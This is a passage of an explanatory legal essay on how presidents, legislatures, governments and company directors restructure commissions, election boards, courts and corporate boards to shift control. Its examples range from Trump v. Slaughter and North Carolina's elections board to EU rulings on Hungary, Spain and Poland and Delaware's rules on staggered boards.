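The dismissals also created a problem for the president, because the commission normally needs three members for a quorum. Two can act for six months after its membership falls to two. One of the two Republicans departed in August 2025, leaving Acting Chairman Peter Feldman as the only commissioner. Karen Sessions joined on August 19, 2026, but the six months had run out by then, so two members were not enough. The commission regained its quorum when Brien Lorenze took office on September 8, as the CPSC announced in *U.S. Consumer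 Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026).

Feldman said the agency had achieved record enforcement results that year, but former staff said in Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* that they feared more than a year of cuts had left it weaker than ever. Both could be partly right. Staff can keep working without a quorum, as they did at the Election Assistance Commission, but the commission must vote to adopt new safety rules.

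### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changes

The FTC followed the same pattern as the CPSC. Trump inherited two Republicans and three Democrats, a margin of −1. The former chair, Lina Khan, resigned within weeks, which left the commission evenly split. In March 2025 Trump fired the other two Democrats, including Rebecca Slaughter, bringing his margin to +2. FTC commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party (Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026). Neither rule protected the Democrats from dismissal, and the party cap didn't reserve their seats for their party.

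In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissals by six to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the FTC uses executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues on the government's behalf. Because the Constitution gives that power to the president, he concluded, the president must be able to dismiss the people who exercise it. Slaughter argued that Congress had relied on the old precedent when it created independent agencies. Roberts answered that long practice could not save an unconstitutional arrangement, and cited *Chadha*, which struck down a device Congress had used for fifty years.

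Each ruling removed a safeguard that had made Congress more willing to delegate power. Before 1983, Congress could let a president reorganise agencies while keeping a veto for itself, and before 2026 it could give a commission broad powers while shielding the commissioners from dismissal. In earlier cases the Court struck out only the unlawful protection against dismissal and left the rest of the statute in force. If it does the same with other commissions, they will keep their powers after losing their independence.

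Gorsuch agreed with the ruling but was uneasy about this result. He asked whether Congress would have given commissions so much power had it known that presidents would control them. Congress could take the powers back, but the Congressional Research Service notes that he expected a president to veto the attempt. Overriding the veto would take two-thirds of both houses, as it did under the 1933 reorganization law.

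A president who can fire commissioners has less reason to abolish a commission. Abolishing the FTC would take an act of Congress, and the president could lose the use of the agency's powers under some eighty statutes. Firing two commissioners took no legislation and kept those powers available.

Restructuring a commission can still do things that dismissing its members cannot. The next president can replace a predecessor's loyal commissioners within months, but needs Congress to recreate an abolished commission. Loyal commissioners are also still bound by the duties in their statutes, whereas a law or an approved plan can abolish those duties. Merging a commission into a department gives its decisions to a secretary, who doesn't need a quorum and has no colleagues from the other party.

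Congress could make these limits stricter by requiring larger quorums or supermajority votes, which the Congressional Research Service lists as possible responses. A supermajority rule would have to count vacant seats too, because otherwise a president could satisfy it by firing the minority members.

### The Federal Reserve exception

The Federal Reserve is the main body where restructuring could still matter more than dismissal. Its board has seven governors with staggered fourteen-year terms. In August 2025 Trump announced that he was removing Governor Lisa Cook, whose term runs to 2038, over alleged mortgage fraud before she joined the board. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that governors' protection from dismissal without cause is constitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Cook could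 stay because Trump had not given her enough notice or a proper chance to respond, as explained in Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026).

The Court based the exception on history. In *Slaughter*, Roberts compared the Federal Reserve with the First and Second Banks of the United States, which influenced monetary policy without being under full presidential control. The dissenters asked why only monetary policy should qualify for the exception, and how closely the Federal Reserve must resemble those early banks to keep it. The second question matters for restructuring because a law that gave the board very different work might weaken its claim to the exception.

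If a president had no allies on the Federal Reserve Board and no governor left early, appointing four of the seven governors would take most of two terms. Congress could shorten that wait by adding seats, and nothing in the *Cook* ruling appears to prevent it. The Reorganizing Government Act might have offered another route. It excludes only the Government Accountability Office and its head from the bodies a plan can cover, so a president could apparently have proposed moving the Federal Reserve's functions to the Treasury.

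## How do US legislatures rebuild commissions and election boards to shift control?

A legislature can restructure a commission by passing a statute, while a president needs Congress's help. North Carolina's Republican legislature has tried six times since 2016 to take control of the State Board of Elections away from Democratic governors. The first five attempts failed, but the sixth gave Republicans a majority on the board in May 2025.

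The board writes election rules, hears disputes over results and chooses early voting sites when county boards disagree. From 1901 the governor appointed its five members, no more than three of them from one party. Three seats went to the governor's party, as ProPublica notes, so the board had a partisan majority long before the recent fight. The *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), filed by Governor Josh Stein's lawyers, lists the attempts to change the board.

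| Attempt | Members | Who appoints | Party balance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 law | 8 | Governor and legislature, four each | 4–4 | Trial court struck it down, March 2017 |
| April 2017 law | 8 | Governor, from party chairs' lists | 4–4 | State Supreme Court struck it down, January 2018 |
| 2018 law | 9 | Governor, from lists | 4–4, plus one from neither party | Trial court struck it down, October 2018 |
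| 2018 amendment | 8 | Governor, from legislative leaders' lists | 4–4 | Voters rejected it, November 2018 |
| October 2023 law | 8 | Legislative leaders | 4–4 | Trial court blocked it |
| December 2024 law | 5 | State auditor | At most 3 from one party | In force since spring 2025 |

### The even split and *Cooper v. Berger*

Roy Cooper, a Democrat, won North Carolina's governorship in November 2016. According to WRAL's *Divided court throws out legislative changes to NC elections board*, legislators held a special session before he took office and merged the elections board with the State Ethics Commission. The ethics commission's sitting members were to become the new board's first members. After a trial court struck down that law, the legislature let the governor appoint all eight members, but he had to choose four from each party chair's list.

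The even split only cut the governor's margin from +1 to 0, but other details favoured Republicans. The board needed five votes to act, and legislators kept the existing executive director in post until May 2019. Each county board would have two members from each party. In even-numbered years, when the main elections are held, its chair would come from the second-largest party, and Republicans were then second by registration.

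The state Supreme Court struck down the 2017 law by four votes to three. In *Cooper v. Berger*, Justice Ervin (2018) relied on a test from a 2016 case that a Republican governor had won against the same legislature. Under that test, the governor must have "enough control" over an executive board to see that the laws are faithfully executed, and the court measures control by the power to appoint, supervise and remove members. Cooper had to choose half the members from his opponents' list and could dismiss members only for misconduct or neglect. He could block the board's actions but could not make it act, and Ervin considered carrying out policy, as well as blocking it, part of the governor's duty.

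A dissent in *Cooper v. Berger* argued that half the seats is not a minority, and that enough control does not require a majority. The dissent has a point, because the majority's reading comes close to entitling the governor's party to run elections in which the governor may be a candidate. But early-voting sites have to be chosen, and a board split four to four can't choose any if one party's members all object. Ervin objected to the even split in combination with the limits on supervision and removal, and did not rule out even splits as such.

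Cooper had accepted that the legislature could merge the two agencies, and challenged only how it chose and ran the new board. Two weeks after the ruling, legislators passed a version with what Chapelboro called small changes, including a ninth member from neither party, and a divided trial court rejected that too. They then asked voters to put an eight-member board in the constitution, and 62 percent voted no. In December 2018, the North Carolina General Assembly's *Session Law 2018-146* (2018) ended the merger and returned elections and ethics to separate bodies. If legislators' aim had been to combine the agencies, they could have kept the merged agency and given the governor his majority.

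The dispute also left North Carolina without a sitting elections board for about nine months from June 2017. The state had no board again for a month from late December 2018, during an investigation into absentee-ballot fraud in a congressional race.

### The move to the state auditor

The 2023 law went back to eight members and let legislative leaders choose all of them. A trial court called it the most blatant removal of a governor's appointment power since the earlier cases. While the appeal was pending, Stein, a Democrat, won the governorship in the 2024 elections, but a Republican, Dave Boliek, won the race for state auditor. In December the legislature overrode Cooper's veto of a bill that put the auditor in charge of the board. The bill also provided hurricane relief, according to Carolina Public Press. No other state has its auditor oversee elections.

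The new law dropped the even split between the parties, which legislators had proposed five times since 2016 in the name of bipartisanship. Once a Republican held the power of appointment, they kept the old five seats, with at most three members from one party. This reversal is the best evidence that control was their aim throughout.

Legislators' lawyers argued that North Carolina spreads executive power among several elected officers and that the constitution leaves the auditor's duties to be "prescribed by law" (WUNC, 2025). Stein's lawyers replied that if the legislature could move any duty to whichever officer it prefers, it could control how the laws are carried out. In April 2025 a trial court ruled for Stein 2–1. The majority, one Democratic and one Republican judge, held that *Cooper v. Berger* settled the matter, according to Carolina Journal's *Three-judge panel rules for Gov.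 Stein in legal battle over elections board*.

A week later the Court of Appeals suspended that ruling in a three-sentence order, without explanation or oral argument. Boliek named new members the next day. The board went from a 3–2 Democratic majority to a 3–2 Republican majority and replaced its executive director, Karen Brinson Bell, with Sam Hayes, according to Carolina Journal's *NC Supreme Court allows Auditor Boliek to maintain elections board appointments*. On May 23 the state Supreme Court voted 5–2 not to intervene. Justice Allison Riggs, dissenting, accused the majority of inventing reasons for an unexplained order (WFDD (2025)).

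The new majority has tightened the rules on absentee ballots, made it easier to reject ballots and twice refused an early-voting site at the country's largest historically Black college. All of these votes followed party lines, according to Saksa (2026) in *North Carolina appellate court OKs Republican lawmakers’ scheme to maintain GOP control*. Saksa writes for Democracy Docket, which strongly opposes the takeover, but the outlet's opinion doesn't change how the members voted. The auditor, Boliek, also had influence over county boards. His liaison to them, Dallas Woodhouse, resigned in July 2026 as more of the pressure Woodhouse had put on them over early-voting plans became public, according to Michels (2026) in *NC auditor's former liaison resigns amid furor over pressuring county elections board*.

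On September 16, 2026, the Court of Appeals upheld the 2024 law in a two-to-one vote on party lines. The majority reasoned that the 2023 law had given the board to the legislature, while the 2024 law transferred it between two elected members of the executive. Ervin had left room for this in a footnote that took no position on departments run by other elected officers. But the majority also reasoned that "policy preferences have no role in the administration of election laws", which is hard to accept because Ervin had listed choices the law leaves to the board, including the number, location and hours of early-voting sites. The parties have been fighting over those choices.

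Stein has taken the case to the state Supreme Court, according to Law360's *NC Gov. Hauls Election Board Appointment Fight To Top Court*. The justices had already scheduled arguments for November 10 in two related cases, one of them about his appointments to other boards. Kokai reports in *Top NC court to weigh balance of executive, legislative powers* that legislators asked the court in those cases to overrule *Cooper v. Berger* altogether. Two weeks after the court agreed to hear the cases, the legislature passed a budget that takes another 84 appointments from the governor, according to NC Chamber's *NC Supreme Court to Hear Separation of Powers Cases* (2026).

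### Wisconsin and Georgia

Wisconsin's legislature replaced a nonpartisan board with one split between the parties. From 2008, six former judges ran the Government Accountability Board, which oversaw elections, ethics and campaign finance. A panel of appeals court judges proposed candidates, the governor chose among them, and the state senate confirmed his choices. The board took part in an investigation of whether Governor Scott Walker's campaign had illegally coordinated with outside groups. The state Supreme Court ended the investigation in July 2015, and that December Walker signed a law abolishing the board.

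Wisconsin replaced its Government Accountability Board with two commissions, one for elections and one for ethics. The elections commission has three Democrats and three Republicans and needs four votes to act. Legislative leaders of the two parties choose four members, and the governor picks the other two from the parties' lists of former local election clerks. Republicans had some grounds to complain about the old board, since state auditors found in 2014 that it was late with several duties. But the new law also ended the board's open-ended budget for investigations, which would not have reduced delays.

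In Wisconsin, Republicans gained a veto over the regulator's actions, though neither party gained a majority. The veto was enough if the aim was to prevent another investigation, but Democrats could use it too. In 2023 the three Republican commissioners voted to reappoint the administrator, Meagan Wolfe, so that the Republican senate could reject her. The three Democrats abstained, which left the motion one vote short, and Wolfe stayed on after her term expired. The state Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that she could lawfully do so.

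In March 2021, Georgia's legislature changed who sits on the State Election Board but kept the number of voting members at five. Until then, the secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, chaired the board, and each house of the legislature and each major party chose one other member. Raffensperger, a Republican, had refused Donald Trump's request to "find" enough votes to reverse the 2020 presidential result. The legislature took away his vote and gave the chair to a nonpartisan member whom both houses elect, which raised the number of voting members it chooses from two to three. Supporters made the reasonable argument that Raffensperger should not lead a board that reviewed investigations by his own office. The same law let the board suspend county election officials.

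This shift does not show up in a count of party labels, because Republicans lost a seat on paper. It was also less complete than the statute suggests, because the governor appoints the chair when the legislature is not in session, as Brian Kemp did in 2022 and 2024. The board changed direction in May 2024 after an ordinary appointment, when the speaker of the house replaced one Republican with another, Janelle King. Shortly before the presidential election, she and two other Republicans passed new rules on counting and certifying votes over the objections of the chair and the Democratic member. In 2025 the Georgia Supreme Court struck down four of the rules because the board had gone beyond the powers a legislature can give it.

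### What state constitutions add

The North Carolina constitution states that the legislative, executive and judicial powers "shall be forever separate and distinct", a clause the US Constitution lacks. Both constitutions require the chief executive to take care that the laws are faithfully executed. Ervin relied on the two North Carolina provisions to limit how the legislature may compose a board. *Trump v. Slaughter* gave the president the power to dismiss commissioners but left Congress free to set the number of seats.

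State constitutions can also give voters a direct say. North Carolina's legislature could propose a constitutional amendment, but voters had to approve it, whereas Hungary's parliament could amend the constitution alone. Voter approval was North Carolina's only safeguard that did not depend on who sat on a court. The state elects its supreme court justices, and the court has gone from four Democrats and three Republicans in 2018 to five Republicans and two Democrats now.

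A governor's appointment power is less protected in a state with several elected executives, because a hostile legislature can give the appointments to one of the others. In North Carolina, the legislature needs only one ally among the ten elected executives on the Council of State, which includes the governor and auditor. In January 2026 the state Court of Appeals upheld one such transfer, which gave a utilities commission appointment to the Republican treasurer (Carolina Journal, *Appeals Court favors lawmakers over Stein in judicial, utilities case*). Congress has no rival officer to whom it could give a president's appointments, and it can't keep them for itself because the US Supreme Court ruled in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that Congress may not appoint officials who enforce federal law.

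### How Congress has rebuilt federal bodies

Within those limits, Congress has rebuilt federal boards for different reasons. The Banking Act of 1935 replaced the eight-member Federal Reserve Board with a seven-member Board of Governors. It removed the treasury secretary and the comptroller of the currency, whose jobs had given them seats on the old board, and gave governors staggered fourteen-year terms. It also gave the board seven of the twelve votes on the committee that buys and sells government securities, where the regional reserve banks had held all the votes.

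Most of the Banking Act of 1935's changes to the Federal Reserve Board concerned how it functioned, and removing the treasury secretary reduced the president's influence. But a transitional provision ended every sitting member's term on February 1, 1936, which let Franklin Roosevelt choose the whole new board. He kept only two of the six appointed members. He had already chosen five of the old board's eight members, counting the two ex officio members, so he hardly needed the opportunity.

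In 1947 a Republican Congress enlarged the National Labor Relations Board, which decides disputes between unions and employers, from three members to five. The extra members let the board hear more cases by sitting in panels of three. Expansion usually helps whoever fills the new seats, in this case Harry Truman, a Democrat who had vetoed the bill. Republicans thought the board favoured unions, and the House had first voted to abolish and replace it. The final law left the three members in office. Congress changed what the board did without choosing its members, by giving the decision to prosecute to a separate general counsel and rewriting the labour law that the board applied.

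Ronald Reagan and Congress fought for control of the Civil Rights Commission when it was reconstituted in 1983. The president then appointed all six members, and at most three could belong to one party. Reagan wanted to replace three members who had criticised his policies. His nominees were all Democrats, so they satisfied the party cap, but they shared his opposition to racial quotas. When the Senate did not confirm them, he fired the three sitting members in October, and two of them sued.

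The commission's legal authority was about to expire, which forced a compromise. Congress created the present eight-member commission, with half the members appointed by the president and half by Congress, and allowed dismissal only for neglect or misconduct. Congress could appoint members despite *Buckley* because the commission investigates and advises but has no enforcement power. Congressional leaders reappointed the two members who had sued. Reagan's side still won the majority because House Republicans used one of the four congressional appointments to select Robert Destro, a Democrat whom Reagan had nominated earlier that year. The new commission soon opposed quotas, which the old one had defended.

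Each party could hold at most half the seats both before and after the change. The cap applied to party membership, but the dispute was about quotas, on which Democrats disagreed with one another. North Carolina's cap did not protect the governor's majority because it allows three members from one party without specifying which. It therefore permitted a Democratic majority under the governor and a Republican one under the auditor.

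## When does European law forbid ending a term of office by reorganising the institution?

The Banking Act of 1935 ended the term of every Federal Reserve Board member on the same day, and no court stopped it. European governments have less freedom to do this. They can merge, rename or abolish an institution, but since 2012 two international courts have repeatedly ruled against governments that used a reform to remove people from office early.

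The EU's Court of Justice, in Luxembourg, interprets EU law. The European Commission can sue a member state there, or a national court can ask the Court what EU law means and then decide its own case. A state that loses to the Commission must comply. If it does not, the Commission can ask the Court to impose financial penalties. While a case is pending, the Court can order the state to suspend a law.

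The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is not an EU body, applies the European Convention on Human Rights in the 46 countries of the Council of Europe. People who have lost their posts can sue the state there themselves. The court can find a violation and award money, but it can't strike down the law that removed them. Very occasionally it has ordered reinstatement, as it did in 2013 for Oleksandr Volkov, a Ukrainian Supreme Court judge whom parliament had dismissed.

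### Abolishing the office

Hungary replaced the office of data-protection commissioner with a new authority, ending András Jóri's six-year term as commissioner almost three years early. EU law required data-protection authorities to act "with complete independence". Hungary argued that this only protected an authority from instructions while it did its work. It also argued that no individual had a right to the job, and that a state free to choose the type of institution must also be free to choose who ran it. Hungary added that Jóri disliked the new model and had said he would not lead it.

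In *Commission v Hungary* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected these arguments. It held that independence required more than freedom from instructions. If a government could end a term by restructuring the office, the commissioner would face that threat throughout the term and might start deciding cases the way the government wanted without being asked. The Court called this "prior compliance". It needed no evidence that Jóri had behaved this way, because the risk alone was incompatible with independence.

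Hungary reasonably replied that officials who hope for a second term or another public post also have a reason to please the government, yet nobody thought EU law banned renewable terms. The Court did not answer this directly. The difference is probably that a renewal decision comes once, on a date known in advance, while a government that can abolish an office can do so at any time, even the week after an unwelcome ruling.

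The Court accepted that states may change the type of institution they use. But the old commissioner and the new authority had essentially the same tasks, and the authority took over the commissioner's open files. The change of model was therefore not an objective reason to remove Jóri without a transitional arrangement that let him finish his term. A government can hardly claim that such a job has disappeared, because EU law requires every member state to have a data-protection authority, so the tasks always pass to somebody.

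### Merging several regulators

Spain had a more convincing reason for its reform. In 2013 it merged eight bodies, including its telecoms, energy, postal and competition regulators, into a single National Commission on Markets and Competition (CNMC). The government wanted to save money and regulate the network industries consistently. The merger also let it appoint a new board. *Towards a higher degree of independence of competition authorities* (Pico and Rodríguez-Toquero Aymerich, 2017) reports that the press accused the government of choosing members for their politics instead of their expertise.

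Bernardo Lorenzo, the telecoms regulator's president, and Xabier Ormaetxea, a board member, began six-year terms in May 2011. The government dismissed both on October 11, 2013, effective October 7. Members of the other regulators also lost their posts early, but only these two sued. Spain's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether EU telecoms law allowed the merger and the dismissals. Since 2009 that law had let states dismiss the heads of telecoms regulators only if they no longer met conditions that national law had set in advance.

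The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this question in *Ormaetxea Garai* (Spanish text: Tribunal de Justicia de la Unión Europea, *Sentencia de 19 de octubre de 2016*, 2016). The Court allowed the merger, provided that the new body was as independent and competent as the old one had to be and that people could appeal against its decisions. It did not allow the dismissals, because Lorenzo and Ormaetxea still met the conditions for their posts and a merger was not a ground for removal in Spanish law. The Court also said that a state need not wait for everyone's term to end before it reorganises, but must have rules ensuring that an early departure does not compromise the members' independence.

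The Court did not describe those rules, but Spain had already written some. A 2011 law that changed the composition of the same regulators let each president finish their term, and allowed new board members only once fewer than six sitting members had time left in their terms. Yves Bot, the Advocate General who advised the Court on the case, thought a similar arrangement in 2013 would have satisfied EU law.

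### Lowering the retirement age

A Hungarian law lowered the retirement age for judges and prosecutors to sixty-two, effective January 2012, and those already past that age had to leave by June 30. The Commission sued, but it argued the case as age discrimination at work, so the Court did not have to decide whether the law threatened judicial independence.

Hungary said it wanted the same retirement age across the public sector and more openings for young lawyers. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted both aims as legitimate but found that the law served neither properly, according to its summary of the ruling, *The radical lowering of the retirement age for Hungarian judges* (2012). Hungary was about to raise the general pension age by three years over an eight-year period, but it had lowered the judges' retirement age by eight years almost at once. The judges had no time to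 prepare for pensions at least 30 percent lower than their salaries. The law also did little for young lawyers, because eight age groups would leave in 2012 but only one in 2013, and departures would then slow further as the judges' retirement age rose with the general pension age.

By the time Poland tried something similar, the Court had set a broader rule in a 2018 case about Portuguese judges' pay: under the EU treaty, any national court that may have to rule on EU law must be independent. Poland's law of April 2018 lowered the retirement age for Supreme Court judges from seventy to sixty-five. It affected 27 of the 72 sitting judges, including the court's president, whose constitutional term ran until 2020. Poland's president could let a judge stay for up to six more years but did not have to give reasons, and nobody could challenge the decision in court.

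Poland argued that lowering its Supreme Court judges' retirement age to sixty-five only brought them into line with other workers. It added that 17 of the 27 judges affected had joined the court between 1990 and 2002, when the retirement age was also sixty-five, so they were losing nothing they had been promised. In *Commission v Poland (Independence of the Supreme Court)* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union answered that the reform still ended these judges' careers earlier than the law it replaced, and that other workers could retire at sixty-five but did not have to. The Court also found it hard to reconcile the stated aim of a younger court with a reform that cut five years from judges' careers but let the president add back up to six.

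The Court held that a state may apply a lower retirement age to sitting judges only if the change has a legitimate objective, is proportionate to it, and does not give people reasonable doubt about the independence of the judges' court. Poland failed this test. The Court also objected to the president's power to grant extensions, because a judge waiting for an answer would have a reason to please the president.

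The two cases differ in how much weight the Court gave the government's motives. In 2012 it accepted Hungary's stated aims and asked whether the law served them. In 2019 it drew inferences about motive from the bill's explanatory memorandum, the number of judges affected and the fact that the reform concerned only one court. The 2019 approach deals better with packing, since a government can usually name a respectable aim.

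### The right to challenge a removal

András Baka became president of Hungary's Supreme Court in 2009 for a six-year term. He publicly criticised several of the government's plans for the courts, including the lower retirement age. The new constitution ended his presidency on January 1, 2012, three and a half years early, though he remained an ordinary judge. Parliament had required candidates for the new presidency to have five years' experience as a judge in Hungary, and Baka's seventeen years at the European Court of Human Rights did not count.

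Because the Convention gives nobody a right to remain president of a court, Baka relied on Article 6, which guarantees a fair hearing by a tribunal in disputes about civil rights, and on freedom of expression. Under the Strasbourg court's case law, a state can keep a dispute with an official out of court only if national law expressly excludes that kind of post and the state's interest objectively justifies the exclusion. Hungarian law had let dismissed court presidents sue before the reform, but Baka could not because parliament had written his dismissal into the constitution, which even the Constitutional Court could not review.

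A seven-judge chamber ruled for Baka in 2014. Susi (2014), in *The Baka Case*, describes this as the permanent Strasbourg court's first judgment on whether a country's constitutional reform was compatible with the Convention. Hungary took the case to the Grand Chamber of seventeen judges and lost again in June 2016. The Grand Chamber held that a law cannot both remove an official and take away the official's existing right to contest the removal. It also found that Hungary had punished Baka for his criticism. He had a duty as well as a right to speak about judicial reforms, as the International Commission of Jurists' *European Court* notes, and his removal would discourage other judges from doing so.

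In *Grzęda v. Poland* (2022), the Grand Chamber applied the same approach to a judicial council. Jan Grzęda, a judge of the Supreme Administrative Court, began a four-year term on Poland's National Council of the Judiciary in 2016. The law that let parliament choose the council's judicial members ended his term in March 2018 and gave him no way to contest this. Unlike Baka, he had not lost his position for speaking out. Poland argued that he had no right to a full term, citing a 2017 ruling by the Constitutional Tribunal, after the government had packed that court. The Grand Chamber was not persuaded by the ruling. It held that Grzęda had at least an arguable right to finish his term and that he should have been able to take the dispute to court, partly because the council exists to protect judges' independence.

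Both men won on procedural grounds. Article 6 only entitles an official to a hearing, so a government could allow a lawsuit and still win if national law clearly permitted the removal. The Luxembourg judgments go further, because they treat the early end of the term as the breach.

### A working test

Together, the judgments suggest that a lawful reorganisation must meet three conditions, though no single judgment states them all. The state must have an objective reason for ending the terms as well as for changing the institution. It must let sitting members finish their terms or give them safeguards that protect their independence equally well. Anyone it removes must be able to challenge the removal in court.

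A genuine merger can be lawful. Suppose a government has two allies on each of two five-member regulators and merges them into one five-member board. If the law ends all ten members' terms, the government can appoint five new ones, and its margin (allies minus other members) goes from −1 on each board to +5. If all ten members stay, it has four allies out of ten, a margin of −2, and the board shrinks to five as terms expire. This is slow and leaves a large board in the meantime. Members keep their terms, but the balance between them can still shift. If the government's allies are the most recent appointees, they will leave last, and it could end up with four of the five seats.

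Members with no fixed term need a different arrangement. The Baka judgment quotes several international standards on this. When Armenia planned in 2014 to replace court presidents whose appointments ran until retirement, the Venice Commission objected to the short notice and suggested a transition of, for example, four years. The International Bar Association's standards allow a reorganisation to affect a sitting judge only by "transfer to another court of the same status". These standards are not binding, but courts can measure a transitional provision against them.

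Enlarging an institution without removing anyone passes almost automatically under the rules on ending terms early, because nobody can sue over a lost mandate and the government needs no transitional provision. Poland's 2018 law retired Supreme Court judges early and also allowed the president to add posts to that court for a year. The Commission complained that the retirements and extra posts together would allow an immediate change in the court's composition, but the Court of Justice based its ruling on the retirements.

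The Court could have taken its reasoning further. It said that rules on a court's composition and appointments must leave no reasonable doubt about its independence, and that a major restructuring of a supreme court's membership may itself cast doubt on a reform's aims. Neither statement depends on a judge leaving office. In a 2021 case from Malta, the Court added that a member state may not change its laws in a way that reduces protection of the rule of law. A lawyer could use these passages to build a respectable case against a hostile enlargement, but it would be difficult to distinguish one from an ordinary increase in the number of judges. The Court did not face that problem in the Polish case because judges' terms had been shortened.

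In December 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that Poland's Constitutional Tribunal was not an independent and impartial tribunal, partly because parliament had elected three judges in 2015 to seats that the previous parliament had already lawfully filled. Enlarging an institution creates seats that nobody holds, so the same reasoning would apply only if the appointments broke some other rule.

A constitutional amendment does not help a government before the Court of Justice or the European Court of Human Rights. Hungary ended Jóri's term through transitional provisions of its new constitution, and the Court of Justice held that a state cannot use its constitution to excuse a breach of EU law. In Baka's case, using the constitution weakened Hungary's position because it was the reason he could not get a hearing. An amendment still works well for a government at home, since national courts may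 have no power to review it and the official then has to wait for an international court.

### Offices without a specific rule

Protection under EU law depends on the office a person holds. Jóri could rely on a data protection directive, and Lorenzo and Ormaetxea could rely on a telecoms directive. As Pico and Rodríguez-Toquero Aymerich pointed out in early 2017, EU legislation then contained no explicit rule on the independence of national competition authorities. The members of Spain's old competition commission, who lost their institution in the same merger, therefore had a weaker case than their telecoms colleagues. The EU added such a rule in a directive in December 2018. Central bank governors have the strongest protection of these office holders because they can challenge a dismissal directly at the Court of Justice. In 2019, the Court annulled Latvia's suspension of its governor.

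Many other bodies have no such rule. Hungary ended the terms of its Fiscal Council and broadcasting board in 2010 and early 2011, and the Commission brought no case over either removal. An election commission or an ethics board could be in the same position. Its members might still apply to the European Court of Human Rights, but they would have to show that national law had given them an arguable right to finish their terms. That would be hard if the statute had always let the government dismiss them at will.

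### Getting the job back

People who win these cases seldom return to the office they lost.

| Who | Lost office | Judgment | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian judges and prosecutors | During 2012 | November 2012 | A choice of reinstatement or compensation |
| András Jóri | End of 2011 | April 2014 | His successor stayed |
| András Baka | January 2012 | June 2016 | Damages |
| Lorenzo and Ormaetxea | October 2013 | October 2016 | Seats at the merged regulator |
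| Polish Supreme Court judges | July 2018 | June 2019 | Return to work before the judgment |
| Jan Grzęda | March 2018 | March 2022 | No return to the council |

Delay is the main obstacle to reinstatement. Jóri had less than six months of his term left when the Court of Justice ruled, and Baka's term had ended a year before the final judgment in his case. The other obstacle is the successor. Hungary told the Court of Justice that it could reinstate Jóri only by dismissing Attila Péterfalvi, which would break the same rule it was accused of breaking. The Court replied that this kind of judgment does not settle how a state should comply, and it refused Hungary's request to declare Péterfalvi's term unaffected. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU Court in Luxemburg rules that removal of Hungarian DPA was illegal* concluded that Jóri should get his job back, but he did not.

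The Hungarian judges won after only five months of proceedings, but the government had already filled many of their posts. A 2013 law phased in a retirement age of sixty-five over ten years and offered the judges their jobs back or compensation. Those who had run a court or a division could return to that role only if it was still vacant, so a government mainly interested in who led the courts could accept losing the case. The European Commission (2013) closed the case that November.

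Spain came closest to undoing the removal. In January 2017 the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia de 19 de enero de 2017* (2017) annulled both dismissals and ordered the state to reinstate the two men with back pay and interest, or to compensate them if reinstatement was impossible. On September 22 the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Real Decreto 867/2017, de 22 de septiembre* (2017) appointed Lorenzo to the CNMC's board, and within a week both men had joined the CNMC's regulatory chamber, as the CNMC (2017) announced. By then their original six-year terms would have ended, and the government's first choices had run the merged regulator for almost four years.

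Poland's judges did better because the Court acted before the government could replace them all. On December 17, 2018, it granted every interim measure the Commission had requested, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Polish legislation concerning the lowering of the retirement age of judges* (2019). Poland had to suspend the lower retirement age, let the affected judges stay in their posts, and stop appointing successors. Parliament had passed an amending law in November, and Poland dropped the contested changes in December, according to IntelliNews' *Poland’s Supreme Court reform breaches EU law, the bloc’s top court rules*. The ban on new appointments mattered most, because an unlawful removal is so hard to reverse once a successor has a full term of their own.

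## How does company law limit changes to a board's size and membership?

European courts protect people whose terms a government cuts short, but they have done little about seats added to a board. Judges in the US state of Delaware have ruled on added seats because directors who expect to lose an election sometimes create seats and fill them with allies. Many large American companies, including the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI, incorporate in Delaware. Its Court of Chancery hears disputes about how they are run, and the Delaware Supreme Court hears the appeals.

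Hungary's parliament and North Carolina's legislature changed boards from the outside, but in a company the directors often make the change themselves, to keep out people the shareholders might elect.

### Who sets the number of seats

A Delaware company has a charter and bylaws. To amend the charter, the directors must propose a change and the shareholders must approve it. Shareholders can amend the bylaws by themselves, and directors can too if the charter lets them, as the Delaware Supreme Court (2024) explained in *Kellner v. AIM ImmunoTech*. A bylaw may not contradict the charter.

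The bylaws normally set the board's size. The charter can fix the number instead, or set a maximum and let the bylaws set the number within it. Unless one of these documents provides otherwise, the sitting directors can fill new seats as well as vacancies. A board that can amend the bylaws can therefore enlarge itself and choose the new members at a single meeting.

Shareholders elect the directors, usually all of them every year. Holders of a majority of the shares can normally also remove a director at any time without giving a reason.

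### When a staggered board works

On a staggered company board, directors usually serve three-year terms and a third of the seats come up for election each year. A challenger who wins every contest on a nine-member board has three seats after the first annual meeting and six after the second. Holland (2003), in *MM Companies, Inc. v. Liquid Audio, Inc.*, put the delay in gaining a majority at two years, although a challenger who arrives just before one annual meeting can have a majority about a year later. Staggering also limits shareholders to removing directors for cause, such as serious misconduct, unless the charter allows removal without cause.

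Challengers can avoid this delay if they can add seats, remove directors without cause, shorten directors' terms, or repeal a staggering provision that appears only in the bylaws. In *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards* (2002), the law professors Lucian Bebchuk, John Coates and Guhan Subramanian called a staggered board "effective" only if challengers could do none of these things. By that standard, staggered terms in an ordinary statute are never effective against the legislature that passed it, because the legislature can amend the statute.

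Bebchuk and colleagues studied hostile takeover bids, which the target's directors oppose, from 1996 to 2000. No bidder defeated an effective staggered board by winning elections. Having such a board raised the average target's chance of staying independent from 34 to 61 percent and cut the first bidder's chance of success from 34 to 14 percent. They also estimated that such boards reduced returns to the target's shareholders by 8 to 10 percent.

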